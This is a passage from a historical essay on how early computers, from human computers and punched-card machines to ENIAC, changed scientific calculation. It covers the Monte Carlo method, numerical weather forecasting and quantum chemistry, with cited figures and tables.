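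ENIAC was finished too late to calculate firing tables during the war. The Army signed the contract in June 1943, the engineers completed final assembly in the fall of 1945, and the Army accepted the machine in July 1946. Its first real problem came from Los Alamos. It then moved to Aberdeen, where it did little useful work before 1948. The wartime tables came from human computers and differential analyzers. By Weik's account, engineers at the Moore School made the analyzers at least ten times as productive during the war through a much smaller project than ENIAC, replacing some mechanical parts with electronic and photoelectric ones.

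### From human computer to programmer

In the spring of 1945, the Army asked the eight supervisors in Philadelphia to each name one person they could spare to work on ENIAC. It ruled out the supervisors because it did not want to interrupt the production of tables. Six women became the first group of ENIAC programmers: Kathleen McNulty, Frances Bilas, Betty Jean Jennings, Elizabeth Snyder, Ruth Lichterman and Marlyn Wescoff. McNulty and Bilas had already run shifts on the differential analyzer. Snyder and Jennings wrote the trajectory program for the public demonstration in February 1946, when ENIAC calculated a shell's path faster than the shell would have flown it.

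The women's experience as human computers was useful because ENIAC solved the equations the same way, in small arithmetic steps. They knew the steps and their order. Jennings, by then Jean Bartik, later led a group that helped plan the 1948 conversion.

These six were a small fraction of the staff. When the Army moved the rest of the unit to Aberdeen in November 1945, few of the women chose to go. Ruth Rauschenberger went and calculated bombing tables until she left in 1950 to raise a family. Todd also went, took maternity leave in 1947, and returned in 1951 to join the ENIAC staff. She programmed the laboratory's later machines until 1979. The end of the war broke up the Philadelphia unit before ENIAC could replace it, so the women's careers provide little evidence of what happens to people when a machine takes over their tasks. They do show that some human computers could move to the work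 the machine created.

### The computing groups at Los Alamos

Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs, set up a group of human computers in the summer of 1943. *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) describes how the group worked. Donald Flanders, a mathematics professor from New York, led it. The first human computers were wives of the technical staff, and members of the Women's Army Corps later took over from them. Mary Frankel broke each problem into steps, with one step per row of a worksheet. To average two numbers, for example, a human computer copied the first number in one row, copied the second in the next, added them in the third and divided the sum by two in the fourth.

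By the fall of 1943 the group was struggling to keep up, and the laboratory ordered punched-card machines from IBM. The idea came from staff who had seen Wallace Eckert's astronomy laboratory at Columbia. The machines arrived on April 4, 1944, three days before the man who was supposed to assemble them, so the physicists Stanley Frankel, Eldred Nelson and Richard Feynman put them together from the blueprints.

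The punched-card machines needed more detailed instructions than people did. Archer lists eleven steps for the same average. One machine copied the two numbers and a digit 5 onto a new card, a second put the card in its place in the deck, and a third added the numbers and multiplied by 0.5, because the standard multiplier could not divide. Operators carried the cards from one machine to the next. This was worthwhile for a long deck because the machines could repeat the steps on a thousand cards without further instructions.

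Before the machines arrived, the physicists tested their program on people. In *Los Alamos From Below*, a 1975 talk, Feynman recalled a room of women with desk calculators. Each person usually did every step of a calculation, but for the test one woman only multiplied, another only added, and a third only cubed the numbers on index cards and passed them on. The women worked much faster this way and matched the speed that the physicists had predicted for the IBM machines. However, the women got tired, while the machines could run for three shifts a day.

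Archer also describes an actual race, which Feynman arranged after the machines had arrived to check their results. The human computers kept up for a couple of days and then fell behind. The machines finished the calculation in May 1944. So the first machines to compete with human computers at Los Alamos were hardly faster than a well-organized group of people, and they won because they did not tire. Division of labor had sped up the human computers as much as new equipment was expected to.

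### More problems from the same machines

In its first nine months, the punched-card group finished only three problems. Feynman blamed this partly on what he called the computer disease. Frankel, who ran the group, had become so fascinated by the machines that he spent his time making one print a table of arctangents, which the laboratory already had. In January 1945 it moved Frankel to other work and put Feynman in charge of the calculations.

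The operators were mostly young soldiers with a talent for engineering, and nobody had told them what the numbers were for. Feynman got permission to tell them. He recalled that they then began to work at night without supervision and invented better procedures, and that the group solved nine problems in the next three months, which would be nine times the earlier rate. Elsewhere in the same talk, he quotes a colleague who put the output at nearly two problems a month, which would be closer to six times the earlier rate. Archer reports less than one problem a month before the change and twelve in the four months from April to July 1945.

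The jump in output after March 1945 must have come mainly from the way people worked. IBM had built special multipliers for the laboratory that could multiply three numbers together, and two of the machines could also divide. But the group had been using these since November 1944 and still finished nothing in March 1945. Some of the jump was recovery from poor management, so it is not a fair measure of what reorganization would do for a group that was already running well.

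Archer attributes much of the gain to a scheme for running several problems at once. Each deck of cards had to pass through the adder, the multiplier and the other machines in turn, so a single deck left all but one machine idle. The operators started a second and a third deck, in different colors, to keep every machine busy. This raised the number of problems finished per month but did not shorten the time each one took. Los Alamos National Laboratory says that Feynman and his colleagues reduced the calculations from three months each to less than three weeks, which seems to confuse the time per problem with the rate at which problems were finished.

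Shortly before the first bomb test, the physicist Robert Christy asked for the result of one calculation within about a month, reasoning that the group was finishing a problem every two or three weeks. Feynman told him it was impossible, because the group worked on several problems at once and each took much longer than that. The group managed it by stopping all other work and finding a faster way to correct errors. Previously, when a machine or an operator made an error, they had repeated the calculation from that point. The operators noticed that an error on one card affected only the neighboring cards in the next cycle, and spread slowly from there. So they recalculated a small deck of about ten cards around the error. The small deck went through the machines faster than the main deck of fifty, and when it caught up, the operators replaced the bad cards with the corrected ones.

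More machines did not always help. Los Alamos had too many calculations for its own equipment, so IBM opened a new laboratory at Columbia University in May 1945, with Eckert in charge. The laboratory did calculations on the radiation from the bombs, completing two time steps a day and mailing the results to New Mexico. Archer says it eventually stopped these calculations because physicists could solve the radiation equations faster analytically, using formulas.

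### The origin of the Monte Carlo method

ENIAC's most lasting contribution to research came through the Monte Carlo method, which nobody had in mind when the Army ordered the machine. The method estimates an answer by simulating a random process many times and counting the results. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam said he first thought of it in 1946, while playing solitaire as he recovered from an illness. He tried to calculate the chance of winning a game but found the mathematics too hard. *Stan Ulam, John von Neumann, and the Monte Carlo Method* (Eckhardt, 1987) quotes Ulam as saying he wondered whether it would be more practical to lay out the cards a hundred times and count the successes. Fast computers had just made this approach conceivable for problems in physics, and he immediately thought of problems involving neutrons.

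A physicist can state the chance that a neutron passing through a material will bounce off an atom, be absorbed, or split the atom and release more neutrons. A formula for the behavior of a large population of neutrons is much harder to write. In the Monte Carlo method, the computer follows one neutron at a time and uses random numbers to determine what happens to it.

Von Neumann produced random numbers by squaring a number and keeping the middle digits as the next number. For example, 2345 squared is 05499025, which gives 4990, and 4990 squared is 24900100, which gives 9001. To find how far a neutron travels before it hits something, the program puts a decimal point in front of the number to get x, then multiplies the average distance by −ln x. The value 0.4990 gives 0.70 times the average distance, and 0.9001 gives 0.11 times. The program uses more random numbers to choose the type of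 collision and the neutron's new direction.

The answer improves slowly, however, because making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times the work. If the true chance of winning a game of solitaire is 10 percent, a hundred games give a typical error of √(0.1 × 0.9/100), or 3 percentage points. Reducing the error to 0.3 points takes 10,000 games.

The physicist Nicholas Metropolis, who helped run the first calculations, explains the timing in *The Beginning of the Monte Carlo Method* (1987). Mathematicians already knew about statistical sampling but had largely given it up because the calculations were so long and tedious. Ulam saw that ENIAC made them practical. The physicist Enrico Fermi had used the method in Rome in the early 1930s, with a small mechanical adding machine, to make predictions that astonished his colleagues, but he never published it. Later, while ENIAC was out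 of action after its move, Fermi had a colleague build a small trolley that traced the paths of neutrons across a scale drawing, using random digits to set its direction and distance.

In March 1947 von Neumann sent Los Alamos a detailed plan for a neutron calculation, in 81 simple steps. He thought it would suit either a group of human computers or ENIAC, but clearly preferred ENIAC. *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC*, by Haigh, Priestley and Rope, reconstructs the first run, in April and May 1948, from the machine's log and von Neumann's letters. ENIAC ran 16 hours a day for ten days, and half of that time was productive. It worked through seven problems and punched more than 20,000 cards, most of which recorded what had happened to a neutron.

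By hand, this work would have taken twenty people roughly two to five weeks. At Kippenhahn's rate for a desk calculator, one operation every five to ten seconds, the 81 steps for each card would take one person 7 to 14 minutes, and 20,000 cards would take 2,250 to 4,500 hours. This is a minimum, because some steps needed several operations and ENIAC could follow a neutron through more than one collision before it punched a card. A second run that fall produced about 100,000 cards in three weeks, which would have taken the same twenty people at least three to five months. A laboratory could have done Monte Carlo by hand, but only by giving up most of its other calculations.

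ENIAC's ten days of running followed more than a year of preparation, much of it spent converting the machine so that it could run the Monte Carlo program. Klara von Neumann, John's wife, did most of the work of turning the plan into a program, although she had no mathematical education beyond school. During the first run, people still had to sort the cards between rounds, and copy or discard some to bring the deck back to 100 neutrons. She and her colleagues automated this for the second run. Early in 1949 Metropolis found that one problem in that run was wrong and had to be repeated. The head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos complained that ENIAC was still at an experimental stage for the laboratory's serious work.

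Los Alamos continued to use the Monte Carlo method. The historian Galison points out that physicists had been able to study fission in a working reactor, but after the war they had no controlled fusion reaction to experiment on, so they had to rely on simulation. Other fields took up the method quickly, and by the middle of 1949 it had its own symposium in Los Angeles. According to Archer, Los Alamos still used desk calculators heavily for smaller calculations into the early 1950s.

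### Ulam and Everett

In 1950 Los Alamos was preparing a large ENIAC calculation to find out whether a proposed thermonuclear weapon would work. Before it was run, Ulam and the mathematician Cornelius Everett worked through a much simplified version by hand, using slide rules and desk calculators and estimating many quantities that would have taken too long to compute. Within a few months they concluded that the proposal, as it stood, was unlikely to work. The more detailed ENIAC calculation later that year supported their conclusion.

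The two mathematicians saved time by deciding what to leave out, which a program could not do. Their shortcut was good enough for a yes-or-no question, but it depended on their judgment, and colleagues who doubted that judgment had reason to want the longer calculation. In this case, the ENIAC calculation increased confidence in the answer but did not produce it sooner.

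## Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is the clearest case of a science held back by a shortage of calculation. In 1904 the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed calculating tomorrow's weather from today's by solving the equations of physics, which scientists had known for decades. But nobody could finish the arithmetic before the weather arrived. Forecasters instead compared successive weather maps, assumed that storms would keep moving as they had been, and relied on experience.

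### How to calculate the weather

A numerical forecast starts from measurements of wind, pressure, temperature and humidity. Weather stations are unevenly spaced, so forecasters estimate these quantities at the points of a regular grid. They then apply the equations at every point. Newton's second law gives the change in the wind, the first law of thermodynamics gives the change in temperature, and the conservation of mass and of water gives the changes in density and humidity.

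Each change depends on the differences between neighboring points. Suppose the wind blows from the west at 10 meters per second, and the temperature is 10°C at one grid point and 6°C at the next point to the west, 200 kilometers away. In ten minutes the air moves 6 kilometers, or 3 percent of the distance between the points. The temperature at the first point therefore falls by 3 percent of the 4-degree difference, or 0.12 degrees. After updating every quantity at every point, the forecaster repeats the calculation with the new values. A one-day forecast in ten-minute steps takes 144 rounds.

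Longer time steps would reduce the calculation, but in 1928 the mathematicians Courant, Friedrichs and Lewy showed that errors grow out of control if the fastest waves can cross more than about one grid interval in a single step. Shuman (1979), in *Weather Prediction*, puts the top wave speed in a simple model of the atmosphere at about 240 meters per second, which limits steps to about ten minutes for a grid interval of 150 kilometers. Halving the interval takes eight times as much calculation, because the map then has four times as many points and the forecast needs twice as many steps.

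### Richardson's forecast

The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson was the first to try calculating a weather forecast. He did the arithmetic during the First World War, between trips as an ambulance driver in France, and published it in *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* (1922). Starting from the recorded state of the atmosphere at 7 a.m. on May 20, 1910, he calculated how the pressure and wind would change at two points over six hours.

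Richardson wrote that this work took him "the best part of six weeks". Lynch (1993), in *Richardson's Forecast-factory*, doubts that he meant ordinary working weeks. Richardson estimated that 32 practiced human computers, each ten times as fast as he was, would need three hours for the same job, which implies 960 hours of his own time. To finish in six weeks, he would have had to work about 23 hours a day. Lynch thinks he more likely spent about ten hours a week on it for two years.

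Richardson's forecast had the surface pressure rising by an absurd 145 hectopascals in six hours, about a seventh of the normal pressure at sea level. A modern reconstruction gives almost the same figure, so the error came from the starting data rather than his arithmetic. Surface pressure is the weight of the air overhead, so it rises when more air flows into a column than flows out. If the measurements show air entering one side of a 200-kilometer column at 10 meters per second and leaving the other side at 9, the column gains about 11 percent more air in six hours, and the calculated pressure rises by about 110 hectopascals. In the real atmosphere, inflow and outflow nearly cancel, but an error of one meter per second in the measured wind is enough to create this false imbalance. When researchers smoothed Richardson's data to restore the balance between wind and pressure, his method gave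 a change of less than 1 hectopascal.

Richardson also estimated how many people it would take to calculate the whole globe's weather as fast as it changed. With grid squares 200 kilometers wide, he counted 3,200 columns of air and left out 1,200 in the tropics, where the weather is often predictable. He assigned 32 human computers to each of the other 2,000, for a total of 64,000. He imagined them in an enormous theater with a map of the world on its walls and a conductor in the middle. Lynch points out that 3,200 columns cover only one hemisphere and that the whole globe, tropics included, would take 204,800 people. Calculating five times as fast as the weather changed, to produce a useful forecast, would take more than a million.

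Even a million people would have been too few, because Richardson assumed three-hour time steps. The Courant–Friedrichs–Lewy condition of 1928 limits a 200-kilometer grid to steps of about 14 minutes, which requires roughly thirteen times as much work.

A staff of that size would also have had too few observations to work with, so faster arithmetic alone would have done little for forecasting before about 1940. In *Numerical Weather Prediction*, Shuman (1977) describes American meteorologists' slow progress in measuring the upper air. From 1894 they flew instruments on box kites, which reached about 1.5 kilometers, but never from more than six stations. From 1909 they tracked balloons by telescope, but lost sight of them in cloud. Radiosondes, which are carried by balloons and radio back their readings, came into regular use around the Second World War. Shuman, who worked on the first American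 forecasting computer, considers the observations barely adequate even then, and only over populated regions.

### The ENIAC forecasts of 1950

Von Neumann chose weather forecasting as one of the first big problems for the computer he was building at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and persuaded the meteorologist Jule Charney to lead the work. The Princeton computer was late, so in March 1950 Charney and four other meteorologists went to Aberdeen to use ENIAC instead.

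Charney had made the problem much smaller. The full equations allow fast waves that hardly affect the weather but force the steps to be short. They also depend on the small difference between inflow and outflow that had ruined Richardson's forecast. Charney derived simpler equations without these waves. Charney, Fjørtoft and von Neumann (1950), in *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation*, used the simplest version, which treats the atmosphere as a single layer and follows its spin:

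D(ζ + f)/Dt = 0

Here ζ is the spin of the air relative to the ground, and f is the spin it has because the Earth rotates. D/Dt is the rate of change moving with the air, so the equation means that ζ + f stays the same as the air moves. The value of f is 2Ω sin φ, where Ω is the Earth's rate of rotation and φ is the latitude. It is 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ per second at 45° north and 1.19 × 10⁻⁴ per second at 55° north. When air flows north from 45° to 55°, its spin relative to the ground must therefore fall by 0.16 × 10⁻⁴ per second, which tends to turn it clockwise.

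The team needed only one number at each grid point, the height at which the pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at the surface. The wind can be calculated from how this height varies between points. The program used the heights to calculate the air's spin at each point, worked out how the wind would carry that spin over the next one to three hours, and found the heights that matched the new spin. The grid had 16 by 19 points, up to 736 kilometers apart. ENIAC's memory was too small for a finer grid over so large an area.

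The team worked for 33 days and nights and produced four 24-hour forecasts, for days in January and February 1949. Each forecast took about 24 hours to compute, so the calculation just kept pace with the weather. Most of that time went into handling punched cards. ENIAC could hold only about ten numbers, so it punched its intermediate results onto cards, which the team sorted, copied, merged and fed back in. Every time step needed fourteen card operations. The four forecasts took about 100,000 cards and a million multiplications and divisions. The work would have been harder before the Army rewired ENIAC in 1948. George Platzman, one of the five team members, recalled in Smithsonian Magazine that the change "greatly simplified our work".

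Charney and his colleagues thought better routines alone could halve the time the forecast took. Two years later the Princeton computer, which didn't need punched cards, made the same forecast in five minutes.

Von Neumann estimated that one human computer would have needed five years to do the ENIAC calculations (Lynch, 2008, *The ENIAC Forecasts*). If he meant all four forecasts, each would have taken about 2,500 working hours. A hundred people at a time, or about 300 in three shifts, could then have kept pace with the weather. The Mathematical Tables Project had employed more people than that. The forecasts covered less of the globe than Richardson had planned, and in far less detail, but simpler equations and a coarser grid, not the electronic computer, reduced the number of people needed from his 64,000 to a few hundred.

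The team judged its forecasts by eye. Lynch recreated them from a modern reconstruction of the weather in 1949 and compared them with a forecast of no change over 24 hours. He used two measures, and lower is better for both. The height error is the typical error in the height of the 500-hectopascal surface. The S1 score measures errors in the slope of that surface, and therefore in the wind. An S1 score of 20 is almost perfect, and 70 is worthless.

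| Start of forecast (1949) | The team's verdict | Height error in meters: ENIAC / no change | S1 score: ENIAC / no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 5 | Uniformly poor | 113 / 95 | 61 / 62 |
| January 30 | A number of good features | 99 / 115 | 46 / 63 |
| January 31 | Better still | 93 / 89 | 46 / 58 |
| February 13 | Hard to check, for lack of data | 82 / 81 | 39 / 50 |

A forecast of no change would have had a smaller height error than ENIAC's forecast in three of the four cases, although one of the three was almost a tie. ENIAC's S1 score was clearly better in three cases and about the same in the fourth. The S1 score is probably the fairer measure, because part of the height error was a uniform shift across the map, which does not affect the wind. On January 5 the main storm was too small for the grid, and the forecast moved it too slowly.

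Charney sent the results to Richardson, who asked his wife Dorothy to compare the maps. She thought the computed forecasts were slightly better on average than assuming no change in the weather. Richardson called the results "an enormous scientific advance" over his own.

### Daily forecasts

Forecasters in Stockholm made the first real-time computer forecasts in 1954. That year the US Weather Bureau, Air Force and Navy set up a joint unit, which was issuing forecasts twice a day from an IBM 701 by mid-1955. Morone and Gillis concede in *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction*, an account by the US weather service, that these could not compete with the forecasts people made by hand. The computer forecasts became useful only in 1958.

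The forecasts in those three years were poor mainly because the models were poor, not because the computer was too slow. Shuman's figures for a single-layer forecast of the Northern Hemisphere are 4,000 grid points, 144 steps and about 100 instructions per point at each step, or about 58 million instructions, which the IBM 701 could carry out in under an hour. The early models had more than one layer, so that they could represent how storms draw energy from temperature differences, but they performed badly, and the forecasters went back to Charney's single layer. They also corrected a simplification that had made the winds too strong in places. Daily use helped them find such faults, since they could check every forecast against the weather a day or two later.

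Human forecasters kept their jobs, and the computer augmented their work by giving them a new map to use. It did not take over anyone's arithmetic, because no weather service had employed people to solve these equations every day. The single-layer model could not predict the formation of a storm, but an experienced forecaster could often infer it from the pattern of winds the model predicted. By 1977 machines produced 85 percent of the forecasts at the US National Meteorological Center, while meteorologists at 52 regional offices still wrote the forecasts for the public. Morone and Gillis report that human interpretation has consistently made the computer forecasts more accurate.

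### Why forecasts improved

Over the first twenty years, the skill of American 36-hour forecasts of the winds at about 5.6 kilometers rose from about 30 to 60 percent, on a scale where 0 is worthless and 100 is perfect. Forecasts of wind patterns became useful for about six days ahead, up from three. Shuman, who gives these figures, also reports that the center's computers became more than 500 times faster. Rain was harder to forecast. Forecasts of how much would fall improved sharply around 1960 and then hardly at all for fifteen years. Rain often falls in bands only about 100 kilometers across, which were too narrow for the grids of the time.

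Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, estimate that forecasts three to ten days ahead later improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Bengtsson, Hodges and Froude (2005), in *Global observations and forecast skill*, cite a somewhat faster gain of three to four days in 25 years for an earlier period.

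The length of time forecasts stay useful has grown steadily, while computing power has grown exponentially, because small errors in the starting data multiply as the forecast runs. If errors double every two days, for example, halving the starting errors makes the forecast useful for two days longer, and halving them again adds only another two. Each halving of the grid interval also requires at least eight times as much calculation.

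Observations improved along with computers, and researchers can partly separate the effects by using a modern system to forecast old weather from only the observations available at the time. *Observations, assimilation and the improvement of global weather prediction* (Simmons, 2003) describes such an experiment at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The center used a system based on its 2001 one to produce useful Northern Hemisphere forecasts up to almost six days ahead from the observations of 1958. These were considerably better than its actual forecasts of 1980, even though satellites were adding a great deal of data by then. Bengtsson and colleagues report that modern systems add about two days to forecasts from the observations of 1950–1970, so the balloons of the 1950s were collecting more information than anyone could use at the time.

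Satellite data mattered more in the Southern Hemisphere, which is mostly ocean and had very few weather balloons. Bengtsson and colleagues ran the same model on weather from the winter of 1990–91 with some of the data left out. Without satellite data, Northern Hemisphere forecasts lost only about six hours of useful range. Southern Hemisphere forecasts started with errors as large as those the complete system had after three and a half days, and a better computer could not have made up for the missing data.

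*Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system* (Källén and Magnusson, 2013) attributes most of the improvement in forecasts since about 1980 to better models. Better estimates of the starting conditions also contributed a lot around 2000, while additional observations mattered less. The study does not cover the arrival of the first weather satellites, so it provides little evidence of how much satellites had already contributed. ECMWF has also tracked a forecasting system that it stopped changing in 2007. That system's accuracy score still rose by about 1.5 percent per decade from 2001, most likely because of better observations.

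A better model takes both computing power and knowledge, and these experiments do not separate the two. A comparison by Simmons comes closer. In 2001, ECMWF's daily forecasting system and the system it used for past weather ran similar versions of the model. But the daily system had a grid spacing of about 40 kilometers instead of 125, and it used a more computationally demanding method to estimate the starting conditions, adjusting them until a short forecast agreed with twelve hours of observations. Its forecasts were considerably better. Both advantages required a lot of computing, but a faster computer alone would not have been enough to get them. As Bauer and colleagues note, researchers spent more than ten years developing the new estimation method and putting it to use.

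The computing needed for a forecast has recently fallen again. Machine-learned models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, instead of solving the equations of air flow. In February 2025 ECMWF began running such a model every day beside its conventional one, and reported that it was more accurate on many measures and used about a thousandth of the energy. The new model still depends on the older methods. ECMWF trained it on past weather that a physics-based model had helped to reconstruct, and starts each forecast from conditions that the conventional system estimates.

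## Molecules and crystals

In 1929 the British physicist Paul Dirac wrote that physicists now knew the laws underlying "the whole of chemistry", and that the only remaining difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve. Chemists disliked the idea of their subject becoming a matter of calculation, according to Gavroglu, in *Escaping from the thought forms of the physicists*. For more than twenty years, hardly anyone could do the calculation accurately for a molecule larger than hydrogen. X-ray crystallographers also had more arithmetic than they could do. The physicist William Henry Bragg had pointed out in 1915 that they could find the atoms in a crystal by adding up waves, but a sizable molecule needed more waves than most laboratories could add.

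### What has to be calculated for a molecule

A molecule consists of a few heavy nuclei surrounded by electrons. The nuclei attract the electrons, and the electrons repel one another. Chemists want to know the energy of the whole arrangement, because it determines how strongly the atoms hold together and what shape the molecule takes.

Quantum mechanics describes an electron by a wave function, which gives the chance of finding it at each place. The electrons in an atom or molecule repel one another, so their exact wave function depends on all their positions at once. The British physicist Douglas Hartree, whom Gavroglu quotes, gave the example of a single iron atom in 1948. Its 26 electrons have three coordinates each, so the wave function has 78 variables. A table with only ten values of each variable would have 10⁷⁸ entries, and the solar system does not contain enough atoms to print it.

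Hartree had found a way around this in 1928. He treated each electron as if it moved in the average electric field of the others. He guessed the field, calculated each electron's wave function in it, worked out the field those electrons would produce, and repeated the calculation until the field stopped changing. Park (2009), in *Between Accuracy and Manageability*, notes that Hartree's retired father provided much of the help with the arithmetic in the 1930s.

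Atoms are nearly round, so Hartree could do each calculation along a single line out from the nucleus. This doesn't work for molecules, which aren't round. Around 1950 Clemens Roothaan, a physicist at the University of Chicago, worked out a practical method for them. He built each electron's wave function, called an orbital, by adding together simple functions centered on the atoms, so he only had to find how much of each function to use.

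Most of the work in this method is calculating the repulsion between electrons. The product of any two of the functions describes a cloud of charge, and the chemist needs the repulsion between every two clouds. Each repulsion is an integral, a sum over all possible positions of two electrons. N functions give N(N + 1)/2 clouds and roughly N⁴/8 integrals.

| Functions | Charge clouds | Repulsion integrals | Example |
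|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | Hydrogen molecule |
| 10 | 55 | 1,540 | Nitrogen molecule |
| 20 | 210 | 22,155 | Nitrogen, with twice as many functions |
| 36 | 666 | 222,111 | Benzene |

Except in the third row, the examples use the fewest functions that can describe the molecule. Symmetry makes many integrals zero or equal to one another, but doubling the number of functions still multiplies the work by about sixteen.

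### Hydrogen by desk calculator

In 1927 the German physicists Walter Heitler and Fritz London first explained why two hydrogen atoms form a molecule. They treated the molecule as two slightly disturbed atoms and only estimated the hardest integral in the calculation. Yoshikatsu Sugiura, a Japanese physicist visiting Germany, solved the integral within months. Shou Chin Wang, Nathan Rosen and Sidney Weinbaum then added corrections for how each atom changes near the other.

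In 1933 Hubert James and Albert Coolidge at Harvard stopped treating the hydrogen molecule as two atoms. They wrote its wave function as a sum of terms with adjustable coefficients. Some terms included the distance between the two electrons, so the formula could describe how the electrons avoid each other. No trial formula can give an energy below the true one, so the lowest energy, which means the strongest bond, is the best estimate. James and Coolidge could therefore improve their formula without knowing the true energy.

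Park gives the successive results for the strength of the bond, in electron volts, the usual unit for the energies of single molecules.

| Calculation | Strength of the bond |
|---|---|
| Heitler and London, 1927 | 2.4 |
| Sugiura, 1927 | 3.14 |
| Wang, 1928 | 3.76 |
| Rosen, 1931 | 4.02 |
| Weinbaum, 1933 | 4.10 |
| James and Coolidge, 1933, one term | 2.56 |
| James and Coolidge, five terms | 4.507 |
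| James and Coolidge, eleven terms | 4.682 |
| James and Coolidge, thirteen terms | 4.697 |
| Experiment | 4.725 |

With thirteen terms, the error was 0.6 percent. Going from one term to five added almost 2 electron volts, but the last two terms added only 0.015. Each new term also had to be combined with all the earlier ones, so thirteen terms made 91 combinations, while five terms made 15.

According to Park, the work took about half a year, first on hand-cranked desk calculators and then on motor-driven ones. A rumor had put it at three years. James remembered the weeks when the numbers came closer and closer to the experimental results as some of the happiest of his life.

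The method did not get much further. James tried the lithium molecule, which has six electrons, and found that others had gotten good results for it by luck. They had left out the four inner electrons, and when he included them, the agreement with experiment disappeared. He knew how, in principle, to treat such a molecule to any accuracy, but wrote that "the limits of human patience" restricted the method. He and Coolidge kept trying larger molecules until 1940, without notable success. A 1944 textbook advised chemists to use rougher approximations and settle for qualitatively correct results.

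Demand for calculations on molecules and crystals was also latent, and as in weather forecasting, there were few human computers to replace. James and Coolidge did their own arithmetic, and Hartree's father did calculations for him. Before the war, Robert Mulliken, who led the Chicago group, relied on one assistant, Mrs. C. A. Rieke, for many of his desk-machine calculations.

### Nitrogen in 35 minutes

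Charles Scherr, a doctoral student at Chicago, used Roothaan's method to calculate the nitrogen molecule with all fourteen of its electrons. He had two assistants and desk calculators, and published the result in 1955. In "Broken bottlenecks and the future of molecular quantum mechanics", written in 1958 and published in 1959, Mulliken and Roothaan claimed that a machine could now repeat in 35 minutes what had taken Scherr and his assistants about a year (quoted in Berry 2000, *Robert Sanderson Mulliken*).

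Mulliken (1966) later gave different figures in his Nobel lecture, *Spectroscopy, molecular orbitals, and chemical bonding*, saying that the calculation had taken Scherr two years and that the largest computers could repeat it in about two minutes. Eight years of better machines would explain the drop from 35 minutes to two. Mulliken's earlier figure for Scherr's time is probably closer to the time spent calculating, since he wrote it nearer the event and the two years may include preparation.

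Three people each working 2,000 hours a year put in 6,000 hours. A 35-minute run is about 10,000 times shorter, and a two-minute run 180,000 times shorter. These ratios are plausible, since by Nordhaus's medians the machines of the 1950s were about 6,500 times as fast as the calculators of 1900–1939, and those of the 1960s about 160,000 times as fast.

However, Mulliken added that the two-minute figure did not include writing the program, which he called very difficult and time-consuming. Roothaan's group had written two generations of programs by 1966 and was preparing a third. Once a program existed, the group could use it on one two-atom molecule after another, much as the Army could keep ENIAC set up for firing tables.

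The "bottleneck" in the title was the repulsion integrals, and removing it took usable formulas as well as faster machines. Groups in Japan, Britain, Sweden and the United States had spent years looking for such formulas, and Mulliken dated the first substantial progress to the 1950s. He called programming the computers the crucial next step and credited S. F. Boys at Cambridge with the pioneering work. In a 1950 paper quoted in *Chemical Bonding*, a history of the subject, Boys had argued that the labor of computation was the only obstacle to wave functions of any desired accuracy.

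Boys also proposed using Gaussian functions as building blocks. These fall off with distance r from the nucleus as e^(−ar²). The usual functions fall off as e^(−ar), which matches real atoms well but leads to very awkward integrals when several atoms are involved. The product of two Gaussians on different atoms is a single Gaussian somewhere between them, which makes the integrals much simpler. But Gaussians match atoms less well, so a calculation needs at least twice as many functions, which means about sixteen times as many integrals. That would have made Gaussians unattractive to anyone using a desk calculator, but they became practical once a machine could calculate simple integrals by the thousand. By 1966 several groups were using them.

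About a hundred researchers met in Boulder, Colorado, in June 1959 to review the field. In a report for Physics Today, *Boulder Conference on Molecular Quantum Mechanics*, Ruedenberg wrote that many calculations thought unmanageable less than ten years earlier were now feasible. One speaker presented the energy of the hydrogen molecule at every distance between its atoms, to within 0.0002 electron volts, whereas James and Coolidge had been off by 0.028 electron volts at a single distance.

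### Numbers and understanding

For larger molecules, the machines solved Roothaan's equations well, but the equations were approximate. They replaced the repulsion between electrons with an average, which ignored how electrons avoid each other. This had little effect on some properties. Mulliken reported that calculated dipole moments, which measure how unevenly charge is spread over a molecule, were within 5 or 10 percent of experiment where they could be checked. But calculated bond strengths were often half the true value and sometimes negative, which would mean that the molecule falls apart.

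A bond's energy is a small difference between large energies. For water, Wilson (1976), in *Fifty Years of Quantum Chemistry*, puts the averaging error at about half a percent of the total energy, or 230 kilocalories per mole, while a chemist may care about a difference of one or two. Doing the same calculation faster would not have reduced this error. To reduce it, researchers had to mix many arrangements of the electrons into the wave function, which multiplied the work again.

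Many chemists also doubted that the field needed better numbers. In a speech at the end of the Boulder meeting, Charles Coulson, a theoretical chemist at Oxford, said his colleagues were splitting into two groups almost alien to each other. One group wanted complete accuracy and expected computers to provide it for molecules of up to about 20 electrons. Gavroglu quotes Coulson's complaint that these people seemed prepared to "abandon all conventional chemical concepts". The other group made rough calculations on large molecules, including biological ones, and explained them with familiar ideas such as bonds. Coulson preferred the second approach because he thought quantum chemistry existed to explain the concepts chemists used, though he admitted that none of those concepts could be made rigorous.

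Others went further. Bernard Ransil, who ran calculations in Mulliken's laboratory, reported that some people were calling the computer "disastrous to theoretical chemistry". A few years later the French chemist Alberte Pullman accused her colleagues of aiming only at "the reproduction of known results by means of uncertain methods". Wilson, a Harvard chemist who had written a standard textbook on the subject, thought computers had drawn talented people away from developing new approaches.

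The complaint about reproducing known results was partly fair, but some calculations came before the measurements. Mulliken's colleagues calculated a second measure of charge distribution, the quadrupole moment, for a series of two-atom molecules when experimenters had only just begun to find out whether it was positive or negative for any of them. A new measurement for oxygen then matched the calculated value. Calculations were also useful for unstable molecules, which are hard to measure but no harder to calculate than stable ones.

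Accurate numbers could also show that an accepted explanation was wrong. Ransil argued that familiar terms such as bond order and resonance needed checking against proper calculations. Mulliken, who had helped to invent molecular orbitals, left the programming to others until 1970, when he spent a summer at an IBM laboratory and learned to do it himself at 74. Some of the results contradicted intuitions chemists had formed before computers. That fall he told Berry over lunch, "I don't think I understand molecular orbitals very well."

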